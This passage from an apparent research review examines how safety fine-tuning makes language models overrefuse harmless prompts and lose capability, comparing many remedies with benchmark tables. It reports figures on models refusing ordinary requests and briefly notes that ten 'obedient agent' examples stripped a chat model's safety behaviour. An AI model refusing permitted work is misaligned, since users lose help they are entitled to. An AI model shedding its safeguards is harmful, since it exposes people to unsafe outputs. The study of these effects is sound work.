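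Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the ordinary recipe, then for the recipe with the contrastive stage added. OR-Bench is a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, none of which appeared in training.

| Model | Complied with OR-Bench prompts | Gave safe responses to harmful prompts | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 → 83 | 72 → 81 | 59 → 58 | 41 → 38 |
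| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 → 71 | 95 → 94 | 71 → 70 | 47 → 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 → 85 | 93 → 91 | 61 → 59 | 45 → 39 |

(Another of their tables gives 93 in place of 83 for the smallest model.)

Overrefusal fell sharply for the two larger models, while safety fell by one or two points. Most knowledge scores also fell, by up to six points on OpenBookQA, though Qwen2.5-7B gained eight points on a harder science test. A language model judge rated the larger models' new answers above their old ones only about 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause the model to lose some stored facts because nothing in it is designed to preserve them.

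Overrefusal fell here while most knowledge scores declined, which is the reverse of what erasure predicts. In the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, overrefusal rose while knowledge scores stayed level. If overrefusal mainly reflected missing knowledge, it should have risen as knowledge scores fell in at least one of these cases.

### Harmless look-alikes in the training data

Developers can also train a model directly against overrefusal by including harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. The number of these examples seems to matter. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to the safety training, where they made up about 1% of the data. OR-Bench compliance rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 59% for Llama 3 8B and fell slightly for the smallest model.

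López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used far more refusals in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an existing chat model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions. They first trained it on about 40,000 refusals and nothing else. It then refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%. Its unsafe responses on three tests of general harm, most of it unrelated to politics, fell from 26% to 0.1%. Refusal had spread far beyond politics, which made the model safer but much less useful.

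The researchers then produced pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. They added about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts to training, with a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities on them. To measure the effect, they used 1,539 new pairs:

| | Without legitimate counterparts | With legitimate counterparts |
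|---|---|---|
| Legitimate prompts refused | 32.9% (507) | 4.2% (64) |
| Manipulative prompts refused | 91.9% (1,414) | 87.7% (1,350) |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer legitimate prompts but failed to refuse 64 more manipulative ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Whether this tradeoff is good depends on how much worse it is to help with propaganda than to refuse a legitimate question about an election. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the same classifier that filtered the training refusals also scored the results.

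The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In a separate comparison using about 5,000 general prompts, XSTest overrefusal was 15.2% when another model wrote the answers and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote them itself. The prompts were nearly identical, but Qwen3-8B's answers had also passed a check for refusals, so the change of source may not explain all of the improvement.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a higher proportion of borderline examples kept false refusals low, and that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become comparably safe. *Tulu 3* also reports that harmless prompts that contrast with harmful ones helped reduce overrefusal, but gives no figure.

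### What a level average can hide

The case against erasure so far relies on benchmark scores that barely changed, but a stable score can hide changes in which questions the model gets right. When OpenBookQA went from 34.8 to 34.6 in the first experiment, the net change was one question out of 500. The model could have lost forty correct answers and gained thirty-nine others. Detecting this would require comparing results question by question, and Bianchi and colleagues report only totals.

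Averages over several tests can hide larger differences on individual tests. Across the three kinds of reply that Kim and Kim compared on Llama 3.1 8B, the average of six benchmarks varied by only 0.8 points, but MMLU ranged from 46.5 to 52.3. On Mistral 7B, MMLU varied by seven points. The explanation-only version had the lowest MMLU score on Llama and the highest on Mistral, which suggests that chance differences between short training runs caused much of this variation.

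Average helpfulness in *Llama 2* also stayed level as safety data was added, even though the model became much less helpful on some prompts, because such prompts were rare in the test set. One prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and then invited her out for a slice. The reply scored 0.84 for helpfulness when the model was trained without safety data. After training on all the safety data, the model declined the invitation and objected to the word "abomination", and its reply scored 0.04.

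An unchanged average score therefore can't rule out that safety training removed the particular facts needed for borderline requests. Other evidence makes this unlikely to be the main cause of overrefusal. Kim and Kim changed compliance with harmless prompts by 32 points without changing the training requests. If lost knowledge explained that change, training on replies that open with a stock apology would have to erase facts about balloons and weeds that training on the explanation alone leaves intact. The contrastive stage of Lu and colleagues also counts against lost knowledge as the main cause, since its main objective trains the model to sort prompts without teaching it any answers.

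The look-alike data are weaker evidence because training on the original model's helpful answers could in principle restore lost facts as well as discourage refusal. Distinguishing these effects would require asking the safety-tuned model the plain questions behind the refused requests, such as what a weed is.

Some refusals incidentally contain the answer to such a question. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model that Kim and Kim had trained on stock refusals declined to explain anything that might cause harm or damage, then advised the user to be careful when handling balloons.

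## Reasoning models trained on 1,000 refusals

Refusals made up at most 9% of the data that Bianchi and colleagues used, and benchmark scores barely changed. But when refusals are the only training data, scores can fall by half. The clearest cases come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a chat model to reason often weakens its refusals, so developers may add a stage of safety training afterwards.

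In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability a model loses in this last stage. The title is their name for that loss. They started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model, and fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the data five times. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, high enough that it could itself have caused forgetting.

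They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the same thought comes before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" The other was a sample from a dataset introduced in *SafeChain* (2025), where the thoughts run to several paragraphs and cover why someone might ask and what harm an answer could do.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
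| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

AIME and MATH-500 contain competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four answer options. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave an answer that a classifier judged harmful. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved average accuracy. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

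Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen chat model, testing them only on GPQA. Each cell gives the score before safety training, after DirectRefusal and after SafeChain.

| Model | GPQA | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 / 40.40 / 54.55 | 50.70 / 6.30 / 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 / 34.85 / 41.41 | 29.50 / 1.20 / 30.50 |

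Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point, or two questions out of 198. The thoughts in SafeChain came from a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, and the DeepSeek model in the table had learned to reason from R1's outputs. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles what a model already writes. There is a reason to expect this, because the SFT loss changes the weights less on text that the model already finds probable. Smaller changes should also teach the model less, and its harmful score did fall by only nine points. But LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy after training on SafeChain and became no safer, so the damage doesn't depend only on how much safety the model learned.

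The conjecture could also settle a disagreement over whether training on *SafeChain*'s data preserves mathematics and coding ability. *SafeChain* reports that it does, but Huang and colleagues dispute this based on their s1.1 results. The models in *SafeChain*'s tests were distilled from R1, so the data was familiar to them too.

### What the model lost

The model may have forgotten some algebra and chemistry, or training on 1,000 identical short thoughts may have taught it to stop thinking after a sentence, which would badly hurt its performance on problems that take many steps. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored below the original Qwen chat model on all three tests, so reverting to the chat model's way of answering can't explain the whole loss.

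It may also have refused some of the test questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed that a common coding test supplies the first line of each answer, which announces a Python script. They report that fully fine-tuned models would often refuse to answer without this line, and suspect that it explains the high coding scores after safety training in *SafeChain*. If so, the models could still program once they got past the opening of a refusal, which would mean that safety training had suppressed the skill.

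Scores below chance support the same conclusion. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on several safety datasets. After training on one of them, R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed would score about 10%, so this one must often have failed to give a usable answer. In 859 of R1-ACT's 959 examples, the reasoning ends with a statement that no further consideration is necessary and the answer is blank, so the model may well have learned to leave answers blank.

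The largest apparent loss of common sense is harder to explain. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MetaGDPO*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday life, fell from 77.89 to 30.38, and its MMLU score fell from 79.28 to 46.53. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed at 72.71. Brief thinking cannot be the cause, because it would have lowered the AIME score first.

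Zhang and colleagues observe that training on STAR-1 often made models too cautious to complete tasks. The models had to write out their answers, so refusals may explain part of the fall in scores. But without scores based on how the models rank the answer options, we can't rule out that the training erased knowledge. Two models distilled from R1 lost less on CommonsenseQA (7 and 22 points), which is consistent with the DeepSeek clue.

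In one example from *Safety Tax*, safety training made a model's answer worse, but the answer still contained some of the relevant knowledge. Asked what the "f word" is in Spanish, s1.1-32B eventually gave a vulgar verb beginning with f. After SafeChain training, it concluded that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with that letter, even though the same answer mentioned a form of the verb. After DirectRefusal training, it refused to answer. Huang and colleagues treat the question as harmful, but a language learner might reasonably ask it.

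### Spurious forgetting

Retraining can help distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it has stopped producing. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them and then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

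They then retrained the damaged model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, so the retraining could not supply the tested facts. Accuracy still returned to nearly 100%. Even a model that had finished training on the new people recovered to 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model retains the facts but no longer applies them to the task.

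Safety behaviour can disappear and return in the same way. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals it had written before the obedience training raised that share to about 99%. Ten examples are very unlikely to have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful.

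Freezing the model's lower layers reduced forgetting in the biography experiment. Accuracy on the original people ended at 44%, compared with 11% after ordinary training. Replaying 20% of the old questions worked better, with accuracy ending at 77%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can become unreachable without disappearing. In their simplified model, the subject of each fact i has a representation

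kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a part that all subjects share, eᵢ a part specific to this one, and α the strength of the shared part. Training on new facts then changes the internal state h of every old fact at approximately the same rate:

dh/dt = −α δ

Here δ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together. This preserves the differences between them but favours answers that are common among the new facts, which displace the old answers. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and do lasting damage.

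Both effects also appeared in a transformer, the type of network behind language models. When the new answers resembled those of only one group of old facts, recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly eroded. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

DirectRefusal resembles an extreme case of the shared shift, because every example has the same thought. In the simplified model, the shift recedes once the network has learned each new fact's own answer. Identical thoughts give the network nothing individual to learn, so the shift might persist. This guess extends findings about invented biographies to refusals. Huang and colleagues could have checked it by retraining their damaged model on a few worked problems and testing it on unrelated ones, but they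 did not.

### Rewriting the data in the model's own style

Xie and colleagues followed up on the DeepSeek result. If unfamiliar text causes the damage, safety data in the model's own words should cause less of it. They had s1.1-7B rewrite each thought and each refusal from a dataset in its own words. When a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they kept the original text. They then trained the model on the result with the same settings as before. They call the method distribution-grounded refinement.

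| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy, original → rewritten | Safe responses, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 → 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 → 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 → 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |

Reasoning accuracy is an average over four tests. On MATH-500, the model scored 81.4 before any safety training, 10.2 after training on the original DirectRefusal text, and 65.6 after training on the rewritten text. The 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original data but only to 60.1 with the rewritten data.

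These results are evidence against short thinking being the main cause. In Xie and colleagues' printed example, the rewritten thought, "For safety, I must not answer this question," is not meaningfully longer than the original. Kim and Kim also found that length does not explain overrefusal in ordinary chat models. The longest replies in their comparison opened with a stock refusal, and the effect of those replies was closest to that of bare refusals.

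Rewriting makes the text both more familiar to the model and more varied. Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to familiarity, but their table gives some reason to credit variety instead. Rewriting gained 30 points for DirectRefusal and 21 for R1-ACT, which both repeat a fixed sentence in their refusals. It gained only three for STAR-1, whose thoughts run to several paragraphs and differ from question to question. Separating the two explanations would require comparing these rewrites with equally varied ones from an unrelated model.

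In a further experiment, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the researchers used more of the original DirectRefusal data, up to 600 examples. When they kept the total at 600 and rewrote a larger share of the examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% figures appear to describe the same condition, 600 examples with none rewritten, so single runs of this kind are evidently noisy.

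Accuracy also correlated with how closely a model's solutions to MATH-500 resembled the original model's, and Xie and colleagues conclude that drift from the original model causes the loss in accuracy. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refuses a problem or gets it wrong will produce text unlike a correct solution, whatever caused the failure.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model produce its own safety data from the start, by steering it towards refusal and recording its reasoning. On Qwen3-0.6B, this made the model safer than a standard form of reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning ability.

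### Changing fewer directions in the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept DirectRefusal as it was, fixed thought included, and changed the method of training. They applied LoRA to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. With LoRA's two added matrices, B and A, a weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + c B A

where c is a fixed scale. B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is called the rank. At rank 1, every column of the change is a multiple of the same single column, so the update to each matrix can write in only one direction. Full fine-tuning had changed most matrices of the 14-billion-parameter model in roughly 40 to 100 directions, by the researchers' measure.

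Models trained with rank-1 updates became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original, with slight drops in some cases. Training on this data therefore didn't have to cause the loss, even though every example contained the same six-word thought. Full fine-tuning made many changes that refusal did not require.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman derive an approximate limit on the damage for a much simpler case, a linear model that learns one task and then another:

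loss on the old task ≤ C × (r − r_new) / d_old

C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, r_new is the rank the new task needs, and d_old measures how many directions the old skill is spread across. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the developer allows LoRA rank 2. The old task's loss is then at most about 1% of C if d_old is 100, but it could reach 83% if d_old is 1.2. Full fine-tuning in the same setting brings the loss to at least C. LoRA should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is complex.

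As a check, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and found that LoRA no longer balanced safety and ability well. Their explanation is that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning. But the model was also far smaller than the others, which may matter as much.

Xie and colleagues got a different result with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision. Training on the original DirectRefusal left s1.1-7B's average safety score unchanged at 38.3, so the model had apparently not learned to refuse. Training on rewritten data raised the score to 98.7, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2, slightly above the 57.8 measured before training. They used a learning rate one fifth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, which may be why the original data had no effect.

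### Ten examples are enough for overrefusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety only on harmful questions, so a model that kept its mathematical ability in their experiments may still have refused harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured such refusals and also trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each dataset. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

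| Training data | Examples | Safe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 48.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 69.8 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 56.2 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 18.8 |

They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. The last column is more relevant to judgment. Training on ten refusals can hardly have erased much of what the model knew, yet it went from refusing none of the harmless prompts to refusing about half or more. Much of the overrefusal came from the fixed phrases, which the models repeated in reply to harmless questions.

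The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, while the full set also contains 100 harmless ones. For each harmless request, the thought includes a statement that the request is not harmful, followed by an answer. These examples probably explain why overrefusal was much lower with the full set, though the full set is also larger.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a similar rise in another model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts before safety training, 36.4% after STAR-1 and 41.2% after SafePath. Both methods made it refuse every explicitly harmful request in one test, but it refused less reliably when it had to infer the harmful aim from fragments scattered through a long text. The training increased the model's refusals more than it improved its ability to recognize harm.

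### Rewards for thinking about safety

Training on longer and more varied safety reasoning can do very little harm to a model's usefulness. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on examples of reasoning that becomes hesitant or goes wrong and is then corrected. Scores on two mathematics tests and a coding test changed by at most two points, and the models refused fewer harmless prompts than conventionally trained models did.

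*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only 100 SFT examples to teach the model to assess a request before answering. It then uses reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring whether the thought assesses the request, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the thought and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. Training also includes mathematics, coding and general problems, and a step called gradient projection removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with training on these problems.

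For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average over five tests of general ability was 65.5 before training, 64.8 after SAVeR² and 61.5 after plain SFT on STAR-1. With SAVeR², MMLU rose from 48.6 to 50.4, but the coding score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7, so Sun and colleagues' claim to effectively eliminate the tax is too strong. The model was also an easy case, since even plain SFT lowered its average by only four points. Without gradient projection, it still scored 90.6 on MATH-500, compared with 93.1 with projection and 92.8 before training.

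Overrefusal rose sharply in the same model while its general ability held. Trained without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 42% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 3%. Its safety scores match those reported alongside the ability tests, so this is apparently the version that gained on MMLU. Sun and colleagues then added harmless requests to the training and rewarded the model for judging them safe and answering them well. Refusals on XSTest fell to 10%, while the average safety score slipped from 99 to 96. On FalseReject, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 65% only to 39%, compared with 8% for the original model, even though the added training requests came from that collection.

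## Ten thousand safety examples: factual recall, replay and constrained updates

In the *Tulu 3* experiment, safety examples made up about an eighth of a broad mixture, and removing them hardly changed the model's accuracy on short factual questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained on refusals alone and got a very different result. (They are not the group behind *SAVeR²*.) They fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 requests from the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o mini. They made three passes through the data, at a fiftieth of the learning rate used in *Safety Tax*.

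Qwen's score on SimpleQA fell from 3.33% to 0.79%, and Llama's from 1.90% to 0.72%. Their MMLU scores fell much less, from 73.50% to 72.00% for Qwen and from 71.07% to 70.00% for Llama. Qwen therefore lost about three quarters of its correct answers on SimpleQA but only 2% on MMLU. SimpleQA tests recall of facts, so fine-tuning appears to have erased some of what the models knew.

### What the fall on SimpleQA means

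SimpleQA is very hard for models of this size. Of its 4,326 questions, Qwen answered about 144 correctly before the safety training and 34 after it. Llama went from 82 to 31. The counts are small, and Sun and colleagues give no error bars. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with their paper, measured the same Llama model at 2.52%, or 27 more correct answers than the 82 reported here. Still, chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because other training runs also lowered scores. DPO on the same requests lowered Qwen from about 3.3% to 1.57% and Llama from about 1.9% to 0.25%, and SFT lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1.48% to 0.37%.

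The small MMLU losses, however, could well be due to chance. Nearly all the reported scores are multiples of 1/1,400, which suggests a sample of 1,400 questions. If so, Qwen answered 21 fewer correctly and Llama 15 fewer.

A bigger difficulty is that the share of correct answers on SimpleQA can't show whether a fall came from wrong answers or from refusals. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) contains an extreme case from another test of factual questions. On its Arabic questions, Qwen3-8B scored 8.8% and the smaller, older Qwen2.5-3B scored 11.0%, but Qwen3-8B left 81.2% of the questions unanswered, against 27.8% for Qwen2.5-3B. Of the questions each attempted, Qwen3-8B got 47% right and Qwen2.5-3B 15%.

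Sun and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, but we can calculate how many questions each model would have to leave unattempted for withheld answers alone to explain the result. If Qwen stayed as accurate on the questions it still attempted, it would have to stop attempting 76% of those it attempted before. For Llama the figure is 62%. These are large shares, but Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of SimpleQA unattempted without having just been trained on 10,000 refusals. Some of the questions might also invite a refusal. About a quarter of the answers are people's names, and one question asks for the full name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. A model trained only to refuse might treat that as a request for private information.

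Several other results suggest that the models withheld knowledge rather than lost it. After Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with LoRA, using SFT and then DPO, it answered none of the 4,326 questions correctly but still scored 64.79 on MMLU. Llama, after the same two stages, scored 10.27 on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25. A model that had only forgotten its science would not score so far below chance, so Llama must often have refused or failed to give a usable answer.

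Llama's weights also held more facts than its original SimpleQA score suggests. In *STAIR*, an instruction to reason step by step raised that score from 2.52% to 4.09%, or 68 more correct answers, and a prompt cannot add facts to the weights. The same instruction lowered an older Qwen model's score from 3.79% to 3.03%. Zhang and colleagues also tested an existing safety method, a two-step form of DPO, which lowered Llama's SimpleQA score to 0.74% and its score on a test of privacy awareness from 0.42 to 0.05. They attribute the first drop to lost factual knowledge and the second to overrefusal. A simpler explanation is that overrefusal caused both.

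None of this rules out erasure. Picking the right answer from four options takes a weaker memory than producing it unaided, so training could weaken faint memories enough to lower the SimpleQA score without lowering the MMLU score. A model that gets 3% of SimpleQA questions right presumably has many faint memories. Counting the unattempted questions before and after training would help considerably in determining whether knowledge was erased, and turning the same questions into multiple choice would help even more.

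The experiment also provides almost no evidence about judgment. Qwen's XSTest score rises from 65.50 to 87.00, but Sun and colleagues used only the 200 harmful prompts and counted full and partial refusals together, so a higher score is better. They left out the harmless prompts and so did not measure overrefusal, and we cannot check whether the models that lost the most on SimpleQA also misjudged the most requests.

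### What the remedies cost

Sun and colleagues compared four ways to reduce the losses. The first is replay, which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. They replayed 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with rated answers. The second is merging, which averages the model's weights from before and after safety training. The third is LoRA, and the fourth is their own version of gradient projection, a step that *SAVeR²* also includes.

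Each cell gives Qwen's result, then Llama's. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. StrongReject measures how well a model resists disguised harmful requests, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Training | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | StrongReject | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 / 1.90 | 73.50 / 71.07 | 64.33 / 67.28 | 44.83 / 56.59 | – |
| Safety SFT | 0.79 / 0.72 | 72.00 / 70.00 | 57.30 / 57.12 | 90.48 / 97.27 | 1 h 49 min |
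| With replay | 3.47 / 3.54 | 69.93 / 67.43 | 53.42 / 58.60 | 70.38 / 71.38 | 4 h 5 min |
| With merging | 2.24 / 1.43 | 72.64 / 70.64 | 61.74 / 63.96 | 66.65 / 77.34 | not reported |
| With LoRA | 0.67 / 0.42 | 71.50 / 69.07 | 51.39 / 51.20 | 95.54 / 96.62 | not reported |
| With projection | 3.61 / 2.88 | 73.21 / 70.93 | 63.03 / 60.26 | 87.37 / 94.81 | 2 h 56 min |

(The training times are for one model, which the paper does not name.)

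Replay brought SimpleQA scores back above their original level but worsened StrongReject scores by 20 points for Qwen and 26 for Llama. One likely reason is that refusals became a small part of the training text, since the general examples were much longer and added about 21 million tokens to the original 4 million. Bianchi and colleagues had made models much safer with an even smaller share of refusals, but they tested plain harmful instructions, not disguised ones.

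Replay also lowered MMLU scores further than safety training alone had, and Qwen's GPQA score fell from 34.18 to 23.57, roughly chance level. UltraFeedback's answers came from other models and were not a sample of what Qwen or Llama had previously learned from, so "replay" is a loose term here. On-policy training, which uses the model's own outputs, might avoid some of that damage.

After merging, every score in the table was between those of the original model and the safety-trained one. Qwen recovered 57% of its SimpleQA loss but lost 52% of its StrongReject gain, while Llama recovered 60% and lost 49%. Averaging seems to have undone about half of the safety training's effect, on both safety and factual recall. Lin and colleagues got a better trade-off from averaging after RLHF, but they tried many mixing weights, and this comparison reports only one.

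LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on all three ability tests. This conflicts with the good results Xue and Mirzasoleiman got with LoRA on reasoning models, though they also found that its advantage disappeared on an ordinary chat model. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate for LoRA a hundred times higher than for full fine-tuning. Higher rates are usual with LoRA, but one setting is not enough to judge the method.

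Projection kept SimpleQA and MMLU scores near or above their original levels and lost only two or three points on StrongReject. It took about 60% longer than plain SFT, while replay more than doubled the time. But projection barely helped Qwen on AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered sentences. Qwen's score fell from 77.55 to 69.48 after safety SFT, and was 69.72 with projection and 75.35 with replay.

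The headline comparison in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* makes projection look better than these scores justify. The paper reports an "average gain" over ten benchmarks of 33.91% for Qwen after plain SFT and 39.06% with projection. Averaging each benchmark's percentage change from the original model reproduces both numbers. Under this formula, the fall on SimpleQA from 3.33 to 0.79 counts as a loss of 76%, and the fall on MMLU as a loss of 2%. Without SimpleQA, plain SFT is ahead on Qwen, 46.2% to 42.5%, and the two tie on Llama at 29.3%. The claimed advantage depends on about 120 obscure questions whose answers the safety-trained model may still have retained. The gain of nearly six points on IFEval is a better argument for projection on Qwen.

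### How gradient projection works

A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the safety loss. If that step also happens to raise the loss on general tasks, the two gradients interfere. Projection removes the interfering part, in four steps:

1. Take a small set of reference data for each ability to be protected. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples from UltraFeedback for helpfulness and 200 from HaluEval, a set of questions with true and false answers, for truthfulness. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set, g₁ and g₂.
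2. Find the subspace that these gradients span, meaning every direction one can reach by adding multiples of them. To describe it, scale g₁ to length 1 and call the result u₁. Subtract from g₂ whatever part of it lies along u₁, and scale the remainder to length 1 to get u₂.
3. Compute the safety gradient g and remove the part that lies in the subspace:

 g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

4. Update the weights with g̃ in place of g.

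The justification is that, to first order, a small change Δ in the weights changes the loss on reference set i by about gᵢ·Δ, which is zero when Δ is at right angles to gᵢ. Of all the directions at right angles to every gᵢ, the one opposite to g̃ lowers the safety loss fastest.

A model with just two weights, a and b, makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose both are now 0 and there is only one reference set, whose loss, apart from a constant, is

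L_ref = 3a + 4b + 2(a² + b²)

At the starting point, its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, we hold the safety gradient fixed at (−5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step moves the weights to (0.5, 0). The safety loss falls by 2.5, but the reference loss rises by 2.0.

Projection removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along u₁. The dot product of the gradient and u₁ is −3, so that part is −3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4). Subtracting it leaves (−3.2, 2.4), and the step now leads to (0.32, −0.24). The safety loss still falls, by 1.6. In the reference loss, the terms 3a and 4b contribute 0.96 and −0.96, which cancel.

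The squared terms add 0.32, so the reference loss rises a little even though the step was at right angles to its gradient. The protection therefore holds only to first order. A step half as long would raise the loss by a quarter as much, 0.08, but such increases can add up over many training steps.

The direction that needs protection also changes as the parameters move. After the first step, the reference gradient is (4.28, 3.04) instead of (3, 4). A second step that still used the old direction would raise the reference loss by another 0.96, compared with 0.17 if the gradient were recomputed.

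The real models behaved much the same way. When Sun and colleagues refreshed the reference gradients every 30 steps during SFT, about eight times in all, Qwen scored 3.61% on SimpleQA. Computing the gradients only once gave 1.02%, barely better than no protection. Refreshing them every five steps raised the SimpleQA score only slightly, to 3.68%.

The other limit is the choice of reference data. Two reference gradients rule out two directions in a space with seven billion dimensions. Any ability whose gradient lies elsewhere has no protection, and even for the protected abilities the mathematics concerns the loss on a few hundred examples, not a benchmark score. The choice of data made a large difference to recall:

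| Reference data (Qwen, SFT) | SimpleQA | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.79 | 90.48 |
| UltraFeedback only | 1.16 | 91.60 |
| HaluEval only | 3.70 | 86.09 |
| UltraFeedback and HaluEval, separate directions | 3.61 | 87.43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) only | 3.44 | 91.23 |

The mathematics row is the most surprising. Word problems for schoolchildren don't contain the kind of facts SimpleQA tests, yet using 200 of them as the reference preserved nearly all of Qwen's recall without worsening its StrongReject result. UltraFeedback's general conversations, which surely contain more facts, preserved very little. This would be hard to explain if safety training were erasing facts one by one. Mathematics problems, HaluEval questions and SimpleQA questions all have definite answers, so projection may have protected the model's readiness to give a definite answer.

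The shared shift that Palit and colleagues described would also fit this result, since they too restored recall by removing one direction from each update. Under either explanation, the model kept most of the facts.

### Leaving the layers' outputs unchanged

A related method gives a stronger guarantee. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, with a separate model rewarding safe responses to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They first recorded what each layer received as input on 1,000 general examples. If K is the matrix of these inputs and W the layer's weights, they allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. Then

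(W + Δ)K = WK

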